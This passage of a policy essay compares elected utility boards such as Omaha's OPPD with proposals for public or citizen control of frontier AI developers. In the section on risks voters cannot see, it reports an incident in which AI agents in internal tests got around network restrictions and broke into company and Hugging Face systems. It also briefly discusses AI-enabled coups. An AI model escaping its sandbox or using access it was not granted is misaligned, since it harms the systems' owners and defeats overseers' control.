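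The warning about reliability may well have been right, but it also described the kind of bad fallback that helps staff get a plan approved in Romer and Rosenthal's model. OPPD scheduled 60 minutes for the North Omaha decision at that month's committee meeting, twice as long as for its $2.98 billion operating plan (OPPD, 2025). Directors had time to question the staff's forecast but not to produce their own.

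Nebraska Attorney General Mike Hilgers had also sued OPPD over its plan to end coal burning at the station. He argued that state policy requires public power utilities to provide dependable electricity at the lowest practical cost, and that OPPD was putting other considerations first. Nebraska's voters reelected Hilgers in November 2026. An official elected statewide can therefore sue a locally elected board over a goal that the board's own voters may support.

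### What Omaha's customers pay

OPPD raised its prices by an average of 6.3 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 increase was 6 percent for households, 3.7 percent for commercial customers and 8.9 percent for industrial customers. It added about $7 a month for a household with an average bill of $115.

The larger industrial increase is some evidence that the board isn't protecting big customers at households' expense, but it doesn't prove that data centers pay their full cost. To prove that, OPPD would have to show which plants and lines it built for them and how much of the cost they cover. OPPD (2026) reports that higher power use by industrial customers was the main reason retail revenue was $32.2 million over budget in the first quarter of 2026. Fuel and purchased power cost $36.6 million more than planned, partly because of high market prices during a winter storm.

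OPPD's forecasts of price increases have grown too. In 2023 it expected new power plants to raise prices by about 2.5 to 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. By May 2026 it expected average prices to rise "5–9% through 2029". If that range is annual, a household paying $122 a month in 2026 would pay between $141 and $158 by 2029. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one covered only the cost of new plants.

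Omaha's electricity is still about 30 percent cheaper than the national average, which helps explain why data centers want it. The board also compares its prices with those of nearby states, and in 2026 it considered changing which states it uses. OPPD described a proposal to replace Illinois and Indiana with Minnesota and North Dakota. There may be good reasons for the change, but the board should keep publishing the old comparison too, so that voters can tell whether OPPD's performance has improved or the benchmark has become easier to meet.

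### Less than 100 megawatts left

*Eastern Nebraska is running out of electricity* (Whalen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OPPD estimated it had less than 100 MW available for new or expanding businesses over the next few years. OPPD's chief executive, Javier Fernandez, said any new project needing 2 MW or more might have to wait. Companies already planning to come to eastern Nebraska expected to use more than 2,000 MW.

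A single data center could take all of OPPD's remaining capacity. A factory that needs 5 MW and would employ several hundred people might then have to wait, so the order in which OPPD serves requests also affects which industries can grow. The Greater Omaha Chamber of Commerce wants more capacity, arguing that the region will need more power from OPPD to grow (McLean, 2026, *How much more power capacity could the Omaha area need to support job growth?*).

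OPPD writes a long-term supply plan every five years, and the one due by the end of 2026 is supposed to address the shortage. According to OPPD's *Integrated System Plan Update* (2026), planners enter a demand forecast, the cost of possible new plants, transmission limits, emissions limits and the board's policies into computer models. The models then search for the cheapest combination that meets the reliability and clean energy targets.

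If planners forecast 2,000 MW of demand from data centers, they will use their models to choose plants to serve it, and any public debate about gas versus wind will come after the decision about how much to grow. If OPPD builds for data centers that don't come, its other customers will pay for the extra capacity. If it builds too little, other businesses will have to wait for power. The board could ask for separate plans for low, medium and high data center growth, with household prices for each, and choose the level of growth openly.

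Finding power plants that people will accept is also hard. In *OPPD weighs how to power growth as energy options face resistance*, Anderson (2026) described a debate that October in which the options for meeting demand met opposition. People can object to a data center's electricity use and also to the power plant or transmission line that would supply it.

### What the public can see

OPPD planned public workshops on its supply plan in May, September and November 2026, but it discusses large customers partly in private. Its committee meeting on May 19, 2026, began with a closed session that included 50 minutes on "Large Load Growth Customer Insights". The public session started at 10 a.m., and the public comment period came almost three hours later.

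Some privacy is reasonable, since a company may not want competitors to know where it plans to build and a utility may not want other customers to know its negotiating position. Later that day the committee publicly discussed OPPD's service rules, which include a price schedule for very large customers, according to OPPD's *Resolution 6767 Update to Service Regulations* (2026). Voters can read these general terms, but they can't follow the discussion of who is asking for power or how much.

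Nebraska's state officials have had trouble getting similar information. A bill in the 2026 legislature would have required an annual report on data centers to the Nebraska Power Review Board, the appointed body that approves new power plants. A committee removed the requirement, and the legislature passed the rest of the bill 49–0, according to the board's *Minutes of the April 17, 2026, Meeting* (2026).

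The Power Review Board also wanted the utilities' yearly supply report to explain why it was hard to serve large new customers as quickly as those customers wanted. The utilities' association raised concerns about the scope of the request, according to the Nebraska Power Review Board's *Minutes June 26, 2026* (2026). The board's chairman and another member then met with the chief executives of the state's three largest utilities. The Nebraska Power Association (2026) published the report in August with a seven-page addendum on large customers, so the board's persistence had some effect.

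### The November 2026 election in Omaha

Voters filled three of OPPD's eight seats on November 3, 2026. The totals come from the State of Nebraska's *Official Results* (2026).

| Subdivision | Winner | Votes | Loser | Votes |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Sara Kohen | 22,244 | Christian Mapes | 14,408 |
| 2 | Jay Ignowski | 11,376 | Mark Gudgel | 9,316 |
| 3 | Carol Blood | 17,780 | Jim Smith | 15,403 |

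Lead Locally's *Climate Champions for Nebraska's Public Power* (2026) endorsed Kohen, Gudgel and Blood as candidates who would keep prices reasonable while moving away from fossil fuels. Two of the three won. Kohen promised to prioritize renewable energy and battery storage, and Gudgel wanted faster progress toward OPPD's goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

The result doesn't show whether Omaha's voters want more data centers, since they weren't asked that question. A voter who favors clean energy might oppose data centers so that the coal units can close sooner, or accept them if they pay for wind farms. Voters did have a choice of candidates, with two running in each of the three races. In about three-quarters of the 85 power district contests on ballots across Nebraska that day, only one person was running.

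The new directors take office in January 2027, shortly after the supply plan is due. If OPPD finishes the plan at the end of December, the 120-day deadline for a decision on North Omaha will fall around the end of April. The new board will then have to decide how to act on a forecast and analysis that the outgoing directors oversaw.

### Salt River Project and Washington's districts

In the Phoenix area, the clean energy majority on Salt River Project's (SRP) power board lasted only from May to late August 2026. That gave it very little time to influence the supply of electricity to data centers, because a gas plant or transmission line takes much longer than one summer to plan. The board's choice of a replacement for the director who resigned may therefore affect SRP's data center policy as much as the election did.

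In Washington State, data centers are now an issue in races for public utility district (PUD) boards. *PUD candidates talk about rates, data centers and renewable energy* (Millikan, 2026) reports that three candidates for a seat on Snohomish County's board, including the incumbent, Sid Logan, discussed data centers before the 2026 primary.

Grant County's public utility district, in central Washington, faced a rush of computing customers much earlier. Its cheap hydropower had attracted large data centers since the 2000s, and then cryptocurrency miners, who run computers to earn digital currency. By 2018, new requests for power, many of them from miners, exceeded the county's entire existing demand.

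The elected commissioners responded that year with a separate, higher price for what they called evolving industries. They considered whether new regulation could wipe out an industry, whether its income was unstable, and whether it would make up a large share of the district's load. Miners sued, arguing that the price was discriminatory, but federal courts rejected their challenge. Chelan County's PUD also adopted a separate price for cryptocurrency mining in 2018.

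### Memphis and Colossus

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) offers a comparison because its board is appointed rather than elected. The mayor chooses its five voting commissioners, and the city council confirms them. In 2024 the utility agreed to supply Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models.

The public learned of the project on June 5, 2024, when the local chamber of commerce announced it. Officials had kept the talks confidential, and some city council members complained that they had not known either. The data center was training models by late July.

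MLGW could supply some of the power from its existing system, but xAI wanted 150 MW. Any request above 100 MW needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplies Memphis. The agency's board approved the request in November 2024, more than three months after training had started. In the meantime, xAI ran the computers partly on gas turbines it had brought to the site without first getting air permits.

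Residents could raise objections with MLGW and the council after the announcement, with the Tennessee Valley Authority before its vote, and with the county health department, which decided on an air permit for the turbines. The health department held a hearing in April 2025 and approved 15 turbines that July, about a year after the data center started running.

An elected board might not have made the early talks more open. Omaha's elected directors also discuss large customers in closed session, and a company can build faster than voters can react. An elected board makes a bigger difference after the talks, because Omaha's voters can remove a director over electricity alone, while voters in Memphis can only vote against the mayor or a council member.

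An earlier deadline for disclosing large power requests would help under either system. For example, a utility could publish the size and location of any request above 50 MW at least 60 days before signing a contract, even if it kept the company's name confidential. Residents could then object before construction made refusal expensive.

### Voters and private utilities

The November 2026 elections for the state commissions that regulate investor-owned utilities drew millions of dollars in outside spending, and Democrats won in some Republican states (Krugman 2026, *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*). Democrats won control of Georgia's commission, a year after taking two of its five seats.

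Georgia's new majority will inherit large commitments. In December 2025, shortly before the first two Democrats took their seats, the commission approved about 10,000 MW of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centers. A commission can question later spending and decide which customers pay for it, but canceling plants already under construction is expensive. A commission also doesn't negotiate directly with data centers.

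Voters in Arizona cities have more direct power because the state constitution requires a public vote before a city can grant a franchise, which lets a utility use public streets for its poles and wires. In November 2026 Tucson's voters rejected a new franchise for Tucson Electric Power, the investor-owned utility that serves the city. A single yes-or-no vote can't show whether they were angry about prices, data centers or something else. Rejecting the franchise strengthens the city's position in negotiations, because the company still needs to use the streets, but it doesn't give the city ownership of the utility or control over its contracts.

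### Megawatts, not models

None of the boards described here has set conditions on which AI models a data center may train or how people may use them. The boards decide on amounts of power, prices, power plants and sometimes sites. OPPD's price schedules group most businesses by how much power they use, so the same schedule would apply to a data center whether it trained a frontier model or stored photographs.

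Grant County comes closest to an exception, because its board based its higher rates partly on what customers' computers were doing. The commissioners had a financial reason, which was that miners might leave behind expensive equipment, and they took no position on whether mining was good for society. Utilities commonly treat some uses differently when they affect the system differently. OPPD, for example, has a separate rate schedule for irrigation.

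A board would find it harder to justify charging more for dangerous AI research. Utilities generally have to base price differences on differences in cost or risk to the system, and a model that could help someone make a weapon needs no more electricity than a harmless one of the same size. In Nebraska, the attorney general went to court because OPPD had allegedly put other goals ahead of cost and reliability. AI safety conditions would be even further from the board's legal purpose, so a board would probably need new authority from the legislature.

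A refusal may also change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. That December, state regulators approved the project's contract for electricity from Tucson Electric Power. The council's refusal probably saved water.

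Developers can also bypass a utility by generating their own power. For its second data center in Memphis, xAI placed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A bill in the Nebraska Legislature, *LB1259* (2026), would have set rules for private power systems that could supply a large customer without any electricity from a public utility. An elected board would lose much of its influence over a data center powered this way.

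Two cases are too few to show how often refused projects go ahead anyway. Some may shrink, lose their financing or never have been serious proposals. To find out, researchers would need a list of the large requests that utilities refused or delayed, with the size, proposed site and date of each. They could then compare it with building permits issued elsewhere over the following few years. The annual data center report that Nebraska's lawmakers dropped could have been a starting point for such a list.

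A refusal that doesn't stop a project can still matter by delaying it. If Omaha makes a developer wait three years, the developer may find another site within a year, but it has lost that year. If many utilities were short of power at once, moving would be harder and the delays longer. But these delays would hold up a hospital's computers as much as a frontier developer's, because the board is rationing electricity rather than judging what people do with it.

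## Proposals for public and citizen control of AI

None of the main proposals for public control of AI requires a board elected by the general public. The closest is a plan from a 2026 U.S. Senate campaign in Michigan, which would allow either elected or appointed directors at AI companies. Most of the others rely on officials appointed by politicians, and one would choose citizens by lottery.

| Proposal | What the public would own or regulate | Who would govern | How they would be chosen | What they could decide |
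|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public seats on company boards | Frontier AI companies | A majority of each company's directors | Appointment or election | Anything a company's board decides |
| Public shareholding | Half the stock of large AI companies | Seven commissioners | President and Senate, from congressional leaders' lists | How to vote the stock and whom to put on company boards |
| Public option | AI models and computers that a government builds | A public agency | Appointment and ordinary hiring | Training data, safeguards and access |
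| Utility regulation | Private AI companies | Regulators | Usually appointment | Terms of service and who may own what |
| Citizens' assemblies | Rules for all AI companies, and stakes in the large ones | Ordinary citizens, with expert staff | Lottery | Goals and limits |
| Cooperative | The cooperative's own AI services | A board | Members' votes | Services and prices |
| Bills in Congress | Private developers of frontier models | Commerce Department officials | Appointment | Safety rules and whether to block a model |

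### Public seats on company boards

*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, would reserve just over half the board seats at every frontier AI company for directors who are "publicly appointed or democratically elected, not chosen by shareholders". On a ten-member board, these directors would hold six seats and could outvote the shareholders' directors on who runs the company or whether to release a model.

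The campaign argues that the public should control AI because AI companies are "accountable to no one but their billionaire investors", even though public money paid for the research behind the internet and ordinary people produced the data on it. It says AI "was built off us" and "should work for us, not against us." The plan doesn't explain why directors should be elected rather than appointed. It also doesn't settle who would vote, whether directors would represent districts, or how long they would serve.

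The campaign cites three precedents: Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor, the Federal Reserve's public-interest directors, and American utility commissions' power over major utility decisions. Only the commissions involve popular elections, and only in some states.

### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a more detailed ownership plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. The government would then own half the company, and existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by half.

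An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the stock. According to the bill's text, published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the president would nominate four of its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats are for people with backgrounds in labor, managing public funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

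Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the majority leader and the Speaker normally each belong to their chamber's majority party. They would have to consult senior members of the other party on five seats but could ignore their advice. If one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would control every nomination, though the bill limits any party to four commissioners.

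The commission would also choose as many directors at each company as its shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that cost the company money. Exactly half the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders therefore stresses the power to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", although he also wants the government to push for helpful policies. El-Sayed's extra seat would give the public control rather than only a veto.

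The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from Sanders's office. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it.

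### Public models and public computers

A government could also build its own AI without taking ownership of private companies. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposed a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, modeled on the one that runs Medicare and Medicaid. (Nathan Sanders is a researcher affiliated with Harvard, not the senator.) The agency would train general-purpose models and offer them to everyone at a reasonable price. Private companies could still sell their own models but would have to match or beat the public ones to win customers.

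The agency would decide what data to train on, what feedback to give a model during training, and whose interests to put first when limiting harm. Sanders and his co-authors want political oversight and public participation in these decisions, but they don't propose an elected board. They trust the civil service to do technical work because federal agencies already run space telescopes and particle colliders. They also worry that elections would disrupt this work, since essential technology can't be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years".

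The agency they suggested now looks small. It would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion, or just under $5 billion over three years. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "very large" frontier developer partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. An agency with half that budget could probably build a useful model but would struggle to match the best private ones.

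Apertus is a Swiss AI model that researchers at public universities built on a public supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, concede that it doesn't seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on performance. They praise its openness and its respect for copyright, and hope that public models will push companies to improve on both.

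The *Public AI* white paper (2025) from Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future covers computers and data as well as models. It describes AI systems as more or less public, depending on whether the public can use them, whether they serve public purposes and whether a public body controls them. A state-funded data center that runs a private company's model would therefore be less public than Apertus. Public control in this sense doesn't require an election, since a ministry or university can exercise it.

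Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the government should be able to build AI itself so that it doesn't depend on a few companies for something essential to defense. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center at Vanderbilt University, published the paper.

The National AI Research Resource is a modest American version of public compute. It began as a pilot in January 2024, after an executive order by President Biden, and gives researchers access to computers, data and models that federal agencies and private companies contribute. The National Science Foundation leads the pilot. The president nominates the foundation's director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. In 2023 a federal task force recommended that a steering committee of government agencies oversee the full version. Researchers apply for computing time but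 don't elect the people who run the resource.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, chooses eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

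The consortium is planning CalCompute but won't necessarily run it. It must recommend how to govern the cluster in a report to the legislature due by January 1, 2027, so California hasn't yet ruled out elected seats. The legislature would also have to fund the cluster.

California's SB 1047 would have created a separate regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the development of powerful models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

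### Regulating AI companies as utilities

AI companies could stay private but accept some of the legal duties of railroads, telephone networks and power companies. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman set out this idea in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which the Vanderbilt center published in 2023. They see concentration at several levels of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to AI models.

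One of their remedies is a duty to treat customers equally. A cloud company that also develops models, for example, could not give its own developers cheaper chips than it offers rival developers. Another is separation, which would bar the company from being in both businesses. El-Sayed's plan includes a version of separation that would require Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to give up their controlling interests in frontier AI developers.

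Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* also compares AI models with electric infrastructure, but it focuses mainly on lost jobs and safety. It cites OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Requiring equal treatment of customers would do little to reduce that risk and could make it harder to refuse dangerous customers. A regulator concerned with safety would need the power to license models or restrict their release, as well as the usual powers over prices and service.

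Utility regulation is compatible with either elected or appointed regulators, as state commissions show, though presidents have traditionally appointed the federal ones.

### Citizens' assemblies and cooperatives

One Project, a nonprofit co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, wants the public to hold a "governing share" of large AI companies without letting elected politicians control that share. Its agenda, *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, relies mainly on citizens' assemblies. Organizers choose the members by lottery (sortition) so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence with the help of facilitators, and then decide.

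For AI, the assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable, which safeguards companies must have and what they must disclose. Technical staff would turn those decisions into standards. One Project would build this into an international body, the Global AI Assembly, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would do most of the enforcing, for example by restricting access to chips, and the public would use its stock to add pressure from inside the companies. Local people would still make decisions about particular data centers.

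One Project rejects "popularity-contest elections". It blames elections for polarization, the influence of wealth and short-term thinking, and notes that assemblies chosen by lot "have no donors to please". It would also keep public shares out of any administration's control, so that AI doesn't answer to "whoever won the last election". Assembly members don't need name recognition or campaign money, and they get time to study a subject that most voters would consider only briefly.

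The precedents are weaker than One Project suggests. It cites Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, but those assemblies only made recommendations, and voters decided both issues in referendums. It calls the French climate assembly's recommendations "binding", yet France's government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. One Project also cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", which is easier to support than giving panels the final say.

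A cooperative would let people vote for a board, but only if they joined. One Project mentions PublicAI, a Swiss consumer cooperative that is building AI infrastructure. Under Swiss law, each member of a cooperative has one vote at its general assembly, regardless of how much they have invested. Researchers or small companies could also form a cooperative to govern a shared computing cluster and decide how to divide its time. A cooperative would give no vote to people who are affected by its models but never use its service.

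### How the bills in Congress would choose regulators

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president nominates the department's secretary and the Senate confirms the choice. None of the bills would have the public elect the regulator.

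Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities.

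The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the clearest account of how an official would be chosen. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the organizations that check models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that this under secretary, unlike the department's others, would not need Senate confirmation. The article attributes this to a drafting quirk, since an earlier version gave similar duties to a CAISI director whom the secretary would also appoint. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final arrangement may differ.

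The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, so electing a federal AI regulator would probably require a constitutional amendment. A state could elect its own AI regulator much more easily. El-Sayed's elected directors might also avoid the appointment requirement if courts treated them as company officers rather than government officers.

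### The case for ownership and votes

Supporters of public ownership argue that rules alone won't stay effective. One Project cites American radio, where Congress declared the airwaves public in the 1920s and made broadcasters trustees with duties to their listeners, but industry lobbying removed every meaningful duty over the following decades. An owner can change what a company is trying to achieve, which goes further than forbidding particular actions, as a regulator can. Sanders thinks this includes the power to slow AI down, which a company that fears its competitors may not be able to do alone.

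IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and then rehired its chief executive in 2023, argues that holding powerful companies accountable is too important to leave to "their own appointed board members" or to slow state regulators. It treats this as a question of legitimacy and says that people affected by a decision should have a say in it even if experts would have decided the same way.

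However, public ownership might change the government more than the companies. Sanders and Schneier give the example of the chip maker Nvidia growing in value from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. A public fund with half the stock would gain $2.5 trillion, and at the 5 percent rate in Senator Sanders's bill, it could pay out another $125 billion a year. The prospect of that money would give officials a strong reason to approve Nvidia's chip exports. The bill tells commissioners to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives no such instruction to the members of Congress who would spend the money. Sanders and Schneier propose taxing AI companies to share the wealth and building public models to influence the technology, so that neither goal depends on a higher stock price.

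### The case for expert agencies

People who prefer expert agencies argue that someone must test whether a model can help make a weapon or evade its developer's control, often within weeks and with access to company secrets, and that voters can't easily judge this work. An official who has to campaign may also be tempted to approve a popular product or block an unpopular company. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the SAFE AI Act would give the job to government specialists.

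The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. But a requirement to test models before release means little if companies can release them once a deadline passes, so the government needs enough staff and equipment to finish testing in time.

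Agencies and public votes can be combined. El-Sayed's plan includes an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to test models, and One Project would have experts carry out the assemblies' decisions. The disagreement is mostly about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can help estimate both, but weighing a medical advance against a small chance of many deaths is a value judgment.

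### The case against government ownership

American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns that a government with seats on every AI company's board would use them for political ends. Suppliers would then compete to have "the best relationship with the White House" instead of the best product. Companies could also use their government directors to get contracts or keep out new rivals.

It also warns of a threat to competition. Antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because rivals with a shared director may stop competing. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from coordinating companies, but its directors at every company would have the same employer and goals. A court would probably struggle to distinguish coordination from seven commissioners giving each board the same instructions.

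The more serious worry is that government control of AI could concentrate political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people trying to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work without refusing. If a government that already commands the army and the police also controlled the best models, there would be one less check on its power, and voters might not get another chance to vote it out.

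The same danger applies to a company's chief executive, so it is mainly a reason to have several developers and to keep their owners separate from their regulators. It counts heavily against a design like the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored, in which governments would help a single "AGI Corp" get well ahead, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. In Bostrom's design, the company's charter would strengthen its governance, but no rival would remain if the charter failed.

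An AI company's separation from government ownership has already mattered in at least one dispute. One Project recounts that the U.S. Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards from its AI. One Project considers the designation an arbitrary use of power and a reason for binding democratic rules. But Anthropic was able to refuse because the government didn't own it, and a board with half its directors chosen by a federal commission would have found it harder to refuse.

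## What carries over from utilities to AI

Elected utility boards are a fairly good precedent for a public data center and a much weaker one for a company that develops frontier models. A data center's owner has many of the same problems as a power district, including long-term debt, powerful customers and a staff who know more than the board. A frontier developer mainly makes software, which it can run almost anywhere, and voters may get no warning of its most serious risks.

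| Feature | Utility | Public data center | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Fixed lines and customers | Fixed building, but customers can leave | Models can run in any suitable data center |
| What voters notice | Bills and outages | Noise, water use, effects on bills and taxes | Products, but few signs of rising risk |
| Useful life of its assets | Decades | Decades for the building, years for the chips | Often months for a model |
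| Secrecy | Some contracts | Customers' identities and work | Many of the most important decisions |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people in or near the district | Neighbors, and anyone its customers' models harm | People anywhere |

### Customers and models that can move

A data center's customers can often rent chips in another state, whereas an Omaha household can't buy its electricity from Sacramento. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. Finding enough available chips there could take much longer, especially for training a frontier model, so a public data center would have more influence when chips were scarce.

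Unlike a household served by a monopoly, a customer who can leave doesn't need voters to protect it from high prices. But its ability to leave would weaken a board that wanted to impose safety rules. If the board required three months of tests before a training run, a developer could go to a data center that didn't. Local governments often bargain from a weak position already. *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* (Liu, 2026) argues that underfunded local governments are no match for data center developers.

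A frontier developer's own board would have more control, because its decisions apply to a model wherever the model runs. It would lose that control if someone stole or published the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Sacramento's voters could close a nuclear plant, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that people can copy software without limit, so harmful uses can grow quickly.

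### Risks that voters can't see

Residents who speak at local meetings about data centers mostly talk about what they can see or expect to pay for. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collects 10,202 public comments made to 417 local governments in 2026. Water use was the most common concern, and four in five comments did not mention AI. People who speak at meetings aren't a representative sample, and a building permit hearing isn't a natural place to discuss model safety. Still, the elected board of a public data center would probably hear much more about water than about what the chips were computing.

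Electricity customers find out about a large price increase within a month or two, but a serious AI risk could grow for years without causing any harm. Suppose a careful board runs a 0.1 percent chance of an AI disaster each year, and a reckless board runs a 1 percent chance. Over a four-year term, the careful board has a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and the reckless board a 96 percent chance. Voters who judge by results could hardly tell them apart, and might prefer the reckless board if it made more money.

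Utilities have a milder version of this problem with aging pipes and unfinished power plants. An engineer can dig up a pipe and measure the rust, but researchers have only rough ways to measure how dangerous a model is.

Specialists can also miss warning signs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

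Voters could not have spotted this from outside. They could more easily judge whether a board had ordered regular audits, published the number of incidents and acted on warnings. A candidate could campaign on those questions, though they are much less vivid than a 9 percent price increase.

### Models that change faster than boards meet

A typical utility board meets once a month to govern equipment that lasts for decades. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were updating their models almost weekly. A board that met monthly would face about four updates between meetings and could not sensibly vote on each one.

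Ball concludes that rules should apply to the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, rather than to one model at a time. That would suit an elected board, which already governs a whole organization. The board could decide in advance which test results would stop a release, much as Omaha's and Sacramento's boards give their managers written goals.

Standing rules don't help if staff can't apply them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a developer finished a model every two months and its only testing team needed three months to check each one, it would build six models in a year and finish checking at most four. A part-time director could understand those numbers and ask which models were untested.

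Because AI models are short-lived, a new board could retire a bad one within months, whereas a bad power plant can burden a utility's customers for decades. But frontier developers also make long commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Directors elected to slow a developer down would inherit contracts like these and have to explain to voters why the developer was paying for unused chips.

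### Secrets

Omaha's directors discuss large customers in closed session, and a public data center would have similar reasons for privacy. A frontier developer's board would have stronger reasons, because it might need to discuss a weakness in the company's security or a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and doing so openly could help an attacker.

Open-meetings laws are one of the clearest advantages public utilities have over cooperatives. At a frontier AI developer, secrecy might limit those laws to routine business. If directors needed a federal security clearance to read the most important papers, the government could also keep an elected director from doing much of the job by denying the clearance.

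As a compromise, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor would read the full record of each major decision, and the public would get a summary of who made it, whether anyone objected beforehand and what happened. The developer could withhold other details only for a stated reason and period. Voters could find out that a director had overruled a warning without learning how to exploit the weakness it described. They would still have to trust the supervisor's account of whether the warning was serious.

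### Harm outside the district

A board that serves its own voters faithfully could still make a decision that is terrible for everyone else. In another invented example, a decision earns a district of 1 million people $400 million but carries a risk of worldwide harm with an expected cost of $100 billion. If that cost falls equally on 8 billion people, it comes to $12.50 each. The district's share is only $12.5 million, so its residents would gain far more than they lost.

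The United States, with about 340 million people, would bear about $4.25 billion of the same cost. National voters would therefore have a reason to reject the decision even if they gave no thought to people abroad.

The difference is large enough to argue for limiting local boards to local matters, even though nobody can reliably price such risks and voters do care about people elsewhere. A district board could reasonably decide on a data center's noise, water, debt and prices. Decisions about how much catastrophic risk to accept need a much larger electorate, or a national or international authority that can overrule the district.

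### An invented compute district

In this example, a compute district is a special district that owns a data center and elects its board. All the numbers are invented. The district has 1,000,000 eligible voters, and two candidates are competing for the seat that will decide a contract worth $400 million to one firm.

| | 4% turnout | 60% turnout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Votes cast | 40,000 | 600,000 |
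| Votes needed to win | 20,001 | 300,001 |
| Firm's gain per deciding vote | about $20,000 | about $1,333 |
| New supporters needed to reverse a 52–48 loss | 1,601 | 24,001 |

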